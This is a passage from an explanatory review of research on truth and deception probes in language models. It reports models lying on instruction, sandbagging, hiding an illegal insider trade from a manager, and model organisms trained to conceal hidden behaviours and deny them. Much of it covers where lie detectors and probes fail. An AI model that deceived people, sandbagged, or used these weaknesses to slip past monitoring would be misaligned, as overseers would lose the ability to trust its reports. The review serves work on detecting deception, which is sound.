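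A method by Collin Burns and colleagues also failed with negations. It used no labels and searched for a direction in activation space that classified either a statement or its opposite as true and the other as false. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that true and false statements separate along straight lines in that space, but the line can differ between negated and affirmative sentences.

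In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions. *Social Priors* (2026) uses their model, in which the activations for a statement are approximately

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P reverses when the sentence contains "not". True and false affirmative sentences therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and true and false negated sentences differ along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the sum. Its success on negated ones depends on how far the two directions agree:

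(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe labels true negated sentences false and false ones true, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did. A probe that uses only t_G avoids this problem.

Poulis and colleagues tracked both directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7 of 32, the direction that reverses with "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger's team had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences had an AUROC close to zero on negated ones, meaning it almost always scored false sentences above true ones. So the two directions seem to describe a stage in the computation, and a probe's reading depends heavily on the layer.

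How well a probe detects the correct answer also depends on the kind of question. The truth signal for arithmetic and for counting items in a list appeared in later layers than the signal for plain facts, and it became less reliable as the number of steps grew. For example, a model can look up whether a battery lasts six hours, but it has to calculate whether two of them will cover an eleven-hour flight. A probe trained on simple facts may fail on the second question even if the model has the right answer.

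A probe's accuracy also depends on where the falsehood appears in a conversation. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but poorly if the conversation continued afterwards. Adding a closing request to check the conversation for lies helped a great deal. An unrelated request to count letters also helped a little, so part of the problem was that the conversations ended differently.

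With these precautions, truth probes now perform well on average. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain text and still got AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on statements in chat format. The probe in *Social Priors* had a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 fine-tuned versions of one model, but its median detection rate was 50% at a cut-off that allowed 1% false positives. Such a probe is useful for comparing hundreds of conversations, but less useful for deciding what the model encoded in a single sale.

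### Following the truth through a lie

In these tests, the model only reads the sentences. The shop assistant gave a false answer itself, so we also need to know what happens to the truth signal when a model does that. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) instructed Llama-2-70b-chat, a larger Meta model, to lie about whether easy statements were true. With the prompts that were best at getting it to lie, the model answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

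When a model answers almost every true-or-false question wrongly, that is good evidence that it encoded the correct answers, even without examining its activations. A model that couldn't tell true from false would be right about half the time, so one that is almost always wrong must be working out the truth and reversing it. The activations fit this explanation. Up to about layer 23 of 80, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs, some with 90% accuracy. In later layers, accuracy fell as low as 10% because the probes classified most true statements as false and most false statements as true.

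Campbell and colleagues copied activations from honest runs into lying runs. Copying the outputs of all the attention heads in layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying just 46 heads, 0.9% of the total, raised it to 83%. They had chosen these heads using scientific facts, and the effect was weaker on some other subjects. For statements about inventions, for example, accuracy reached only 40%, compared with 81% for the honest model.

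Wannan Yang and Gyorgy Buzsaki extended this work to 20 models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, in the 2024 experiment where Thormann saw possible evidence of a desire-like state. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* describes three stages, and *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* locates them in Llama-2-7b. The activations for honest and lying instructions separate at around layers 8 and 9, and those for true and false statements at around layers 13 and 14. From about the same point, the direction between true and false in the lying runs begins to turn away from the one in the honest runs, and by about layer 19 the two are opposed. True and false statements have in effect swapped places, and this happens nearer the middle of the network than the end.

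In the same research, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters went through the first two stages but not the third. It never lied when told to, although the researchers tried only one wording of the instruction. Pushing activations towards honesty reduced lying only when applied in the layers of the third stage.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found the same turn in Llama-3.1-8B with a wide range of lying instructions. (Wannan Yang worked on both studies.) It also appeared when they instructed the model to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and when the model had to describe where an object was from another person's point of view. In that last task, the direction for left and right turned although the model was saying nothing false, so the turn isn't specific to lying. It seems to occur whenever a model has one answer and has to convert it into another.

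By contrast, when the model was mistaken, meaning it got a question wrong in at least eight of ten attempts, true and false statements were harder to separate and there was no clear direction to turn. This helps with the first part of the three-part pattern because it distinguishes a model that had the answer from one that did not. The turn also appeared when the researchers gave the model a role, such as a salesperson working for commission, without telling it to lie, which is close to the situation in the shop.

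The swap may occur because activations late in the network have to encode the word the model is about to produce, which is "False" for a true statement under a lying instruction. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe can read the instructed answer from intermediate activations. A truth probe placed too late in the network might therefore detect the answer instead of the truth, which would make it look as if the shop assistant believed its own "Yes".

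Researchers should therefore probe before the directions diverge, but there may be few layers in which to do so. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues found that the directions began to diverge at around layer 9, while Poulis and colleagues found that the general truth direction did not become as strong as the one that depends on "not" until layer 12. The prompts differed, so the layer numbers may not be directly comparable. Researchers also still need to test a probe on false answers, even if it works on honest ones.

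### Removing the lie instead of adding the truth

Copying activations from an honest run into a lying one may not show that the lying model already held the correct answer. The model worked out whether the statement was true during the honest run, so the copied activations may include the answer. The lying model would then answer honestly because it had received the answer, whether or not it already held it.

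Yang and colleagues partly avoided this by averaging activations over many lying runs, which removes the answer to any particular statement, and copying the averages into honest runs. Doing this for a handful of attention heads in the middle layers moved the answers towards lying and turned the truth direction at the same time. They concluded that the lie and the turn have a common cause, but did not conclude that the turn produces the lie.

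Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, switched off components of the model, which adds no information to it. They used open-ended questions, such as asking Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia. They followed the answer as it formed using the logit lens, which takes the model's last step, where it scores possible next words, and applies it to activations from earlier layers. Wrong candidates such as Sydney and Melbourne already appeared at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply.

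Blocking one connection at a time over 200 examples revealed the order of events. The formatting tokens receive information about the subject of the question at around layer 10 and about the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the reply then receives the result at around layer 13. When the model answered truthfully, the formatting tokens did not play this role.

The model got some questions wrong less than 10% of the time when asked normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced false answers on these questions to the level of its ordinary mistakes. In another test, the researchers computed a direction from 200 pairs of honest and lying prompts and added it to the activations. The share of honest answers rose from 20% to 60%, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from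 61.3% to 59.7%.

The switched-off heads could not have supplied the capital of Australia, so the correct answers must have come from the rest of the model. However, some of those heads may pass on the instruction to lie, and without it the model would answer as usual. The experiment shows that the model could produce the right answer, but it may not have computed that answer while it was lying.

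Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia can still give a wrong answer by naming a city at random, so a false answer to an open question is weak evidence that a model knew the correct one. Campbell and colleagues' simpler test gives stronger evidence of this, because getting almost every true-or-false question wrong requires knowing the answers. The shop assistant's single "Yes" is much weaker evidence than the results of either kind of test, since a model that had not looked at the sheet could have said it.

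### When is a truth signal a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann object more generally that a truth probe may track something that merely goes along with truth. Researchers can label only claims that are well settled. Such claims also tend to be easy to check online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people in Western countries, and a probe might pick up any of these properties instead. Ordinary text makes this problem worse because, as *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) points out, it mixes truth with style, topic and how often a claim appears.

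Testing with negations rules out some of these alternatives but not all. If most Westerners believe a claim, most of them reject its negation, so being widely believed in the West reverses with "not" just as truth does. In the shop example, a probe might respond to how familiar a claim is. If hundreds of advertisements in the training data gave the battery life as ten hours, the probe could favour ten even though the model was relying on the product sheet, which says six.

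The four requirements for a belief-like state that Herrmann and Levinstein set out in their later paper are all matters of degree.

| Requirement | What it asks | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is right where the model ought to have true beliefs | Good for simple, settled facts |
| Coherence | The signal respects logic and survives rephrasing | Good for negation in the middle layers, poor in early ones |
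| Uniformity | The same signal works across subjects | Good across factual topics, poor for arithmetic and some conversations |
| Use | The model relies on the signal, as it would on a belief, to choose its output | Some, mostly from true-or-false questions |

They require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs so well. A signal that was usually wrong without hurting the model's performance would not help explain it. They require uniformity more for convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe trained on other subjects could not read its belief about a new one.

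Use is the requirement with the least evidence behind it. Marks and Tegmark could change a model's verdict on a statement by changing its activations along their truth direction. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, though the two produce quite different outputs. A test of use therefore has to assume something about what the model is trying to do.

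Researchers can reduce this dependence by looking at several behaviours at once. They could shift the shop assistant's truth signal for "The battery lasts six hours" towards "false" and ask whether a buyer needs a spare battery for an eight-hour journey. If the advice changes along with the answer to a direct question, the model is probably using the signal as a belief about the battery. If only the direct answer changes, from "True" to "False", the signal may just control how the model answers when asked for a verdict.

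Current truth signals thus meet the accuracy requirement for easy facts and partly meet the other three. This is reasonably encouraging for a figure the model has just read on a product sheet, but less so for a judgement such as whether the device is good value, because nobody can supply undisputed labels for it.

### Evidence that doesn't need a probe

Researchers can also establish what a model believes without reading its activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: a clear statement of the fact in the context, the model's answer when nothing pushes it to lie, and training in which the model could not have done well without learning the fact.

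The product sheet gives the model evidence in its context, but the model may have misread it or had other information. Suppose the device is well known and the model learned from many reviews that it lasts ten hours. It might treat the sheet as a misprint, and its "Yes" would then be honest even though it contradicts the sheet. Asking the model to quote the relevant line would rule out a misreading but would not show which source it trusted.

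To find out what the model answers without pressure, a researcher removes the pressure from the prompt and changes as little else as possible. In the shop, this would mean deleting any mention of sales targets, replacing the buyer's leading question with "How long does the battery last?", and asking many times, because a single answer may be due to chance. If the model almost always answers six hours, but agrees to ten hours under the original prompt, it apparently still held the answer of six hours when it agreed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses data labelled by a similar rule, under which a reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

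This method is attractive because it needs no access to the model's internals, but it can go wrong in at least two ways. One is that the pressure may also carry information, so the model's belief may have changed between the two questions. A buyer who says "It lasts ten hours, I own one" is pushing the model to agree and also giving it a reason to think the sheet is wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports research in which one model's assertion shifted another's internal representation of whether a claim was true.

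The other problem is that the neutral question may cause the model to find an answer it had not found before. The model has to find the figure to answer "How long does the battery last?", but it can answer "It lasts ten hours, right?" with "Yes" out of habit, without consulting the sheet. A correct answer to the neutral question would then show that the model was able to find the figure, but not that it had done so before saying "Yes". A probe on the original conversation can help because it reads the activations from the moment of the false answer.

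The third kind of evidence comes from training. The shop might have had no product sheet but trained its assistant on thousands of documents that all depended on the six-hour figure. If the assistant had learned to predict those documents well, it must have picked up the figure somehow. Most people would accept that a model has learned that Paris is in France in this way, because that fact appears so often in ordinary training data.

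But a model may learn to reproduce a claim in one kind of text without relying on it elsewhere. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used truth probes to check whether training on false facts had made models believe them. The probes gave the false facts high truth scores in multiple-choice questions and more moderate scores in chats. This difference is hard to interpret because the probes also worked less well on chats with the original model. For the shop assistant, a better check would be whether the six-hour figure affects tasks outside its training, such as planning a journey. Cooney and colleagues checked their model organisms on held-out tasks in this way.

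### What exactly is the probe reading?

A truth probe's score could reflect what is true, what the model takes to be true, or what the current text presents as true. These coincide on most test data, so a high AUROC doesn't show which one the score reflects. They would differ if, for example, a battery lasts eight hours, its product sheet lists six, and the shop's instructions describe a salesman who tells everyone it lasts ten.

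No probe could find the eight hours, because nothing in the model's input or training contains that figure. Researchers who label their training statements by the facts can easily forget that a probe can agree with the facts only where the model has information about them. A good probe should also reproduce the model's mistakes. *Social Priors* provides a suitable test, because each of its fine-tuned models had learned that one of four invented worlds was real and the other three were not. A probe that reads a model's beliefs should give the highest scores to claims about the world that model learned was real, and the scores should reverse when the claims are negated.

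The distinction that matters for deception, between the six hours and the ten, is harder to make. There is reason to expect a language model to track what a text presents as true. In the artificial data of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, each passage makes two factual claims and is either reliable or unreliable throughout. A model that recognises an error in the first claim can infer that the passage is unreliable and better predict that the second will also be wrong. The model needs the correct fact to recognise the error, but its best prediction is then another falsehood.

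Experiments on role-play suggest that many existing probes fail to distinguish what is true from what a character believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and many did not reliably flag the characters' falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues had more favourable results, but warn that their probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds. However, they found that the signal separating what people of a historical period believed from what they rejected was almost independent of the truth direction, which suggests that a model can represent truth and belief separately.

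A probe with only two classes, true and false, also cannot show when the model has no view. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) therefore use a probe with more than two classes in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Such a probe would help with the assistant that has no product sheet.

In the shop example, a researcher could keep the six-hour figure in the product sheet and change only how much the model should trust it, such as by adding a note that the sheet belongs to a different device. A probe that measures the model's belief should then give "The battery lasts six hours" a much lower score. If the score stays high, the probe is responding to the sheet's text, and a high score alongside a false "Yes" would not show that the model believed its answer was false.

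## What do deception probes detect?

Researchers train a truth probe on different statements, some true and some false. For a deception probe, they usually keep the statements the same and change only the instruction before them, so that the model gives each statement once as an honest person and once as a dishonest one. Any difference in the activations should then come from the speaker's attitude, not the statement's wording. In the shop example, a truth probe could check the sentence "The battery lasts ten hours", while a deception probe should respond when the assistant is being dishonest about the battery, whatever sentence it uses.

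Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built the probe that several later studies started from. They took its training pairs from earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asks for a dishonest person. The researchers inserted the same true fact as the model's reply to both prompts, such as that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth.

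The training data for this deception probe excluded the activations on the last five tokens of each fact. Before those tokens, the sentence could still have ended truthfully or falsely, so the remaining activations should reflect how the model was about to finish it. Every reply in the data was true and the model had written none of them, so the data contained no deception.

The probe is a logistic regression on activations from layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model. It gives a reply of T tokens the score

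s = (1/T) · Σ w · z_t,

where w is the list of weights, as in a truth probe, and z_t is the list of rescaled activations at token t. Each token gets its own score, and the reply gets the average. A long reply with one dishonest clause can therefore score low.

### The insider trader and the 1% alarm

The researchers tested the probe on replies that Llama wrote itself, in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Honest replies | Deceptive replies | AUROC |
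|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character who has a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Reporting a trade based on insider information | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Answering a direct question about that trade | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Underperforming on purpose in a test ("sandbagging") | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

In the trading scenario, the model works as an automated trader under pressure to make a profit. It receives an illegal tip about a merger and trades on it in about a quarter of the runs. It then reports to its manager, Amy, and the report counts as deceptive if it leaves out the tip. When Amy writes back to ask whether the model had known about the merger, it denies this or avoids admitting it in 96% of cases.

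Another model, GPT-4o, labelled most of the replies, and the researchers set the ambiguous ones aside. For sandbagging, they used Llama's written reasoning, because its instructions were to work out the correct answer before choosing a wrong one. They left a fifth scenario out of their main results because they could not tell whether Llama's false answers came from deception or just confusion.

The researchers set the cut-off so that only 1% of Llama's replies to everyday requests unrelated to deception should score above it. With that cut-off, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies.

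But the 1% applies only to everyday requests. In the four scenarios, honest replies often exceeded the cut-off too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the probe responds partly to whether a situation is related to deception. If so, a shop assistant working on commission might exceed the cut-off even when it correctly answers "six hours".

Individual mistakes are consistent with this. In one test, an employee who had claimed to have led a project admitted that this was untrue when the manager asked for details. The probe scored this honest confession as more deceptive than almost all everyday replies. The researchers suggest that the probe tracks something close to morality as well as honesty. In another test, a student invented a family emergency to excuse a late assignment. The probe scored the lie as deceptive but the apology around it as honest, which brought the average below the cut-off.

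The detection rate also depended heavily on the choice of layer and cut-off. When the researchers read the activations two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the deceptive replies in the two trading scenarios, although it still ranked deceptive replies above honest ones fairly well. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, later found that the published code did not set the cut-off as the paper described. It pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the everyday replies instead of first averaging the scores within each reply. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught in the role-playing scenario fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original cut-off must therefore have been too low, and the probe would have flagged more than 1% of everyday replies.

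The correction leaves the AUROCs unchanged, so the probe still usually ranked Llama's deceptive replies above its honest ones. But GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcripts, because the deception was blatant and often explicit in Llama's written reasoning. These scenarios couldn't show whether a probe finds deception that a careful reader would miss.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are easier to interpret than raw activations, but a probe trained on them performed worse overall than one trained on the raw activations.

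### One direction or many?

The probe works only if a single direction in activation space separates deceptive replies from honest ones. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Caught in the Act* on six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model write arguments for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. They then removed the direction the probe had found from all the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance.

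The probes took about 20 rounds to fail in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two of the larger ones. If deception had a single direction, the second probe should already have failed, so deception in the sense of this experiment is spread over many directions.

That doesn't mean a model has a hundred ways of deceiving, because a probe could be using other differences between the arguments. An argument for a wrong answer may be vaguer than one for the right answer, use different vocabulary or cite less familiar facts. The models had also been instructed to argue for the wrong answers. Boxo and colleagues doubt that this setup captures true deception, partly because they think models may lack the consistency that intentions require.

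In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions and facts in the training pairs, as well as the layers and tokens used. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes performed, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

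They wrote pairs of instructions for sixteen kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe from the original honest-or-dishonest pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, while choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise say is true. There, the original probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

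The 0.797 is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each winner after seeing the results. To check this, they chose a probe using one half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of the trials, compared with about 6% by chance. On new test data they created for each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in only eight of sixteen cases, so the probes are specialised, but far from completely. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies also gave very similar scores and seem to share much of the same signal.

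Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content, because the facts made hardly any difference and the probe never reads the end of the sentence, where the lie would be. This is a good argument that the probes don't depend on a particular subject, but a weaker one for intent, because only the instruction differs between the two halves of a training pair. Pairs contrasting a cheerful speaker with a gloomy one would probably also produce probes that depended on the instruction and not on the facts. The result shows that the model represents the manner or role it has been told to adopt, and an intention to deceive is only one thing such a role could involve.

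Training probes on more varied instructions hasn't solved the problem either. Cooney and colleagues retrained their version of the original probe on the more varied pairs and compared the two versions across many models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The median fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose on some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 0.85 to 0.91), but fell much lower on others, such as Qwen 3.5 27B (from 0.95 to 0.82).

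### New kinds of lie

A detector that recognises deception itself should also recognise kinds of lie that were not in its training data. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues created the benchmark Liars' Bench in 2025 to test this, using models that lied on instruction and models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

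Incorrect labels may explain some of these failures. In one setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question about dangerous science correctly in a harmless context and incorrectly in a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the answers for Llama-3.3-70B. The second model disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A detector that disagreed with the labels on these samples may sometimes have been right.

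In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model itself to detect lies instead of training a probe on activations. The model read a transcript and answered the question "Did you lie?" with A for yes or B for no.

To collect lies, the researchers looked for answers a model gave under pressure that contradicted its neutral answers, then used a judge model to remove doubtful cases. They gathered about 200,000 labelled examples across twelve settings and eight model families. The settings included false statements by a company spokesperson, deliberately bad chess moves and agreement with a user's mistaken opinion.

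They then trained detectors based on Gemma-3 models on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, barely better than asking the model without any retraining. More training didn't close the gap between the two halves.

Where detectors did work on a new kind of lie, it superficially resembled the lies they were trained on. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. Both groups of models pretended to be less capable than they were. But a detector trained on false factual statements did not work on role-play. In the shop example, a detector trained on assistants that agree with their customers might learn only to recognise agreement, and would then flag the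 "Yes" just because it agrees.

Hopkins and colleagues consider two further explanations. Some of the labelled lies may have been reflexes. Adding the judge changed about a quarter of the labels overall and 46% in one of the settings on agreement. The model may also lack information about why it gave an answer. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified the choice with an argument about the subject. If the part of the computation that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, there is nothing for the detector to find. Consistent with this, models detected lies better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had lied.

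The experiment shows how misleading a score of 0.95 can be when the test contains only familiar lies. Probes may not fail in the same way, because a probe uses the model's activations rather than its answers to questions about itself.

### The same liars, two different verdicts

Two studies from 2026 tested probes on largely the same model organisms. Cooney and colleagues found that detection dropped sharply when the lying came from training, but Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI found that most of these organisms' lies were detectable.

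Cooney and colleagues began with lies told on instruction. They put trivia questions to 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, under 64 instructions encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lying. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly when it wasn't pushed to lie. All four of their detectors worked better on more capable models, which suggests that the relevant information becomes easier to read as models improve.

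The first detector was a version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe. For the second, the researchers asked the model fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions after its reply and looked for a pattern in the answers that would suggest lying. The third was a new probe, trained on models that had either answered honestly or lied about which country a city is in. For this probe, the researchers asked the model after each reply whether it had lied, and read the activations at its "yes" or "no". The fourth was another language model that judged the full transcript, including the written reasoning.

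They then turned to their thirteen organisms, which covered seven hidden behaviours. Two of the behaviours were assuming that the user was a woman and assuming that the user was a man. A third was giving wrong answers to maths questions asked in English but correct ones in other languages. The other four were deflecting requests that could harm animals, flattering people who seemed to be Anthropic researchers, inventing citations on AI safety, and self-promotion over other models. All the organisms denied their behaviour when asked.

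| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies told on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| New probe with "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The judge that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage because the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

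The last two columns show different results for the Goldowsky-Dill probe. It still ranked most lies above most honest answers, but its cut-off, which was set using everyday requests, was in the wrong place for these models. Part of the collapse was therefore due to the cut-off and not to how the probe ranked the answers.

To test whether training made the lies harder to detect, the researchers instructed an ordinary model to behave like the organisms with the gender secret. The Goldowsky-Dill probe failed on this model too, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie whether it came from training or instructions. The new probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, so training apparently did make the lies harder for that probe to detect.

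Hollinsworth and colleagues changed both the training data and the probe. About three quarters of their training transcripts end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" Whether "Yes" or "No" is true depends on whether the earlier reply was right, so each word appears under both labels. The probe can only succeed by relating the word to what came before.

Their largest probe is a small network that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe has about 7.6 million parameters. After an organism's denial, the researchers removed its written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They then subtracted the probe's score for the reply "No" from its score for "Yes". The subtraction cancels the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally.

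They tested the probe on all seven hidden behaviours and on an organism of their own. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.94 for four of the seven, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender secrets, and 0.63 for deliberate mistakes in maths. At a cut-off that flagged 2% of honest denials, the median probe caught only 40% of the lies. That accuracy is enough to support an investigation but not to clear a model of suspicion.

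The organism they trained themselves is the most informative because it allows a comparison within one model. A line in its instructions says whether the user is an enterprise customer or has a free account. When enterprise customers ask about computer chips, the model steers them towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. It has no such goal for free users, so the same denial is true. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.745 for free users. At the same cut-off, it flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. Since the model and the denial are the same, the probe must be picking up something that depends on whether the goal is active. In the shop assistant example, this would correspond to detecting whether the assistant encodes six hours while denying it.

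The failure on maths may also have a simple explanation. The organism tends to reason that it is "trained to" underperform, not that it does, and it may not treat the hidden behaviour as a fact about itself when someone merely asks. When the previous turn showed the model getting a maths question wrong, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

### How much of the difference is real?

The headline results differ partly because Cooney and colleagues emphasised balanced accuracy at a fixed cut-off, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasised the AUROC. Comparing AUROCs on the seven shared behaviours narrows the gap but doesn't remove it.

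| Hidden behaviour | Probe by Cooney and colleagues | Probe by Hollinsworth and colleagues, with written reasoning | The same, with the reasoning removed and a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four behaviours: animals, flattery, citations, self-promotion | about 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| Gender secrets | about 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| Mistakes in maths | about 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

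With the written reasoning included, the median is 0.94 for the larger probe and 0.75 for the earlier one. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that probe design accounts for 0.09 of this difference if they compare the larger probe with their best single-layer probe, and for all of it if they compare it with their worst. That leaves up to about 0.11 unexplained. The studies also differed in their training data, their questions, the honest answers they used for comparison, and the points at which they read the activations. Cooney and colleagues averaged over organisms built on two base models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only one of the two. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

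The last column suggests the advantage isn't general. Without the written reasoning, the larger probe did no better than the earlier one on the gender secrets, though the conditions weren't identical. Probe size also mattered little in that test. A simple average of linear probes from six layers had a median AUROC of 0.90 over all eight organisms, compared with 0.91 for the larger probe.

A method without a probe did just as well. The researchers compared how likely the model was to answer "No" or "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" and also got a median of 0.91. On the gender secrets, this self-report did clearly better than the probe, scoring 0.97 and 0.96. So even when a model denies its behaviour, the probabilities it assigns to its next word can show that the denial is false.

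The probes had a larger advantage over self-report on political topics. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six models from Chinese developers 90 sensitive questions on which such models are known to make false statements. With a follow-up question, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. Self-report had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.96 for the five Qwen models. This is probably the most realistic of the tests, because nobody had trained these models to lie for an experiment.

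The test is also easier than it sounds because it includes only answers that a judge model rated almost certainly false or almost certainly true. This excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers. The honest answers came from between 2 and 22 questions per model, so some of the apparent lie detection could be recognition of the question. A rating of false also doesn't establish that the model believed otherwise.

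### The listener is missing from the labels

A detector can learn only from differences between its positive and negative examples. In the studies above, those differences concern the model's instructions, the truth of its statement or the model's own beliefs, but never the listener's beliefs.

| Study | What makes an example "deceptive" | Role of the listener's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | An instruction to be dishonest, before the same true fact | None in training; fixed by the test scenarios |
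| Boxo and colleagues | An argument for a wrong answer | None |
| Natarajan and colleagues | An instruction to deceive in a particular way | Not part of the label |
| Hopkins and colleagues | A reply that conflicts with the evidence or the model's own earlier answer | Sometimes a source of pressure, but not part of the label |
| Cooney and colleagues | A statement the model believes to be false | Not part of the label |
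| Hollinsworth and colleagues | A statement that contradicts what the model has been told or otherwise believes | Not part of the label |

Several of the teams deliberately left intent out. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude both intent and misleading truths. Cooney and colleagues point out that their definition of a lie doesn't require an intention to deceive. Hopkins and colleagues told their judge not to infer intent. Intent is hard to label, so leaving it out made their data more reliable. But as a result, even a perfect score on these tests would be evidence only that the output is false and that the first part of the three-part pattern is present.

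They involve the listener only through the scenario. Amy can be misled only because she doesn't know about the tip, and a user's mistaken opinion prompts a model to agree. The organisms with the gender secret hold a belief about the user, but it concerns who the user is rather than what the user thinks. Amy is equally uninformed in the honest and deceptive runs, so a probe can separate those runs perfectly without using any information about her state of mind.

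A suitable control would keep the false statement the same and vary what the listener believes. The shop assistant could say "It lasts ten hours" to one buyer who believes it and to another who has just read the six-hour figure aloud. Every labelling rule based on known falsehoods would put both replies in the same class. If a probe scored them equally, it would be detecting the falsehood. If it gave the reply to the first buyer a higher score, that would be the first sign that it was responding to an attempt to mislead, provided the researchers could rule out the buyers' different words as the cause.

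## Do language models represent what the listener believes?

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner treated deceptive behaviour in young children as evidence that a child can represent another person's false belief. According to Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Wimmer and Perner reasoned that a deceiver has to plan for the other person's mistake as a step towards a goal. A child who can't conceive of a mistaken belief can't set out to produce one. This inference doesn't carry over to language models, because a model's false answer may come from error or habit. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that models represent other people's beliefs.

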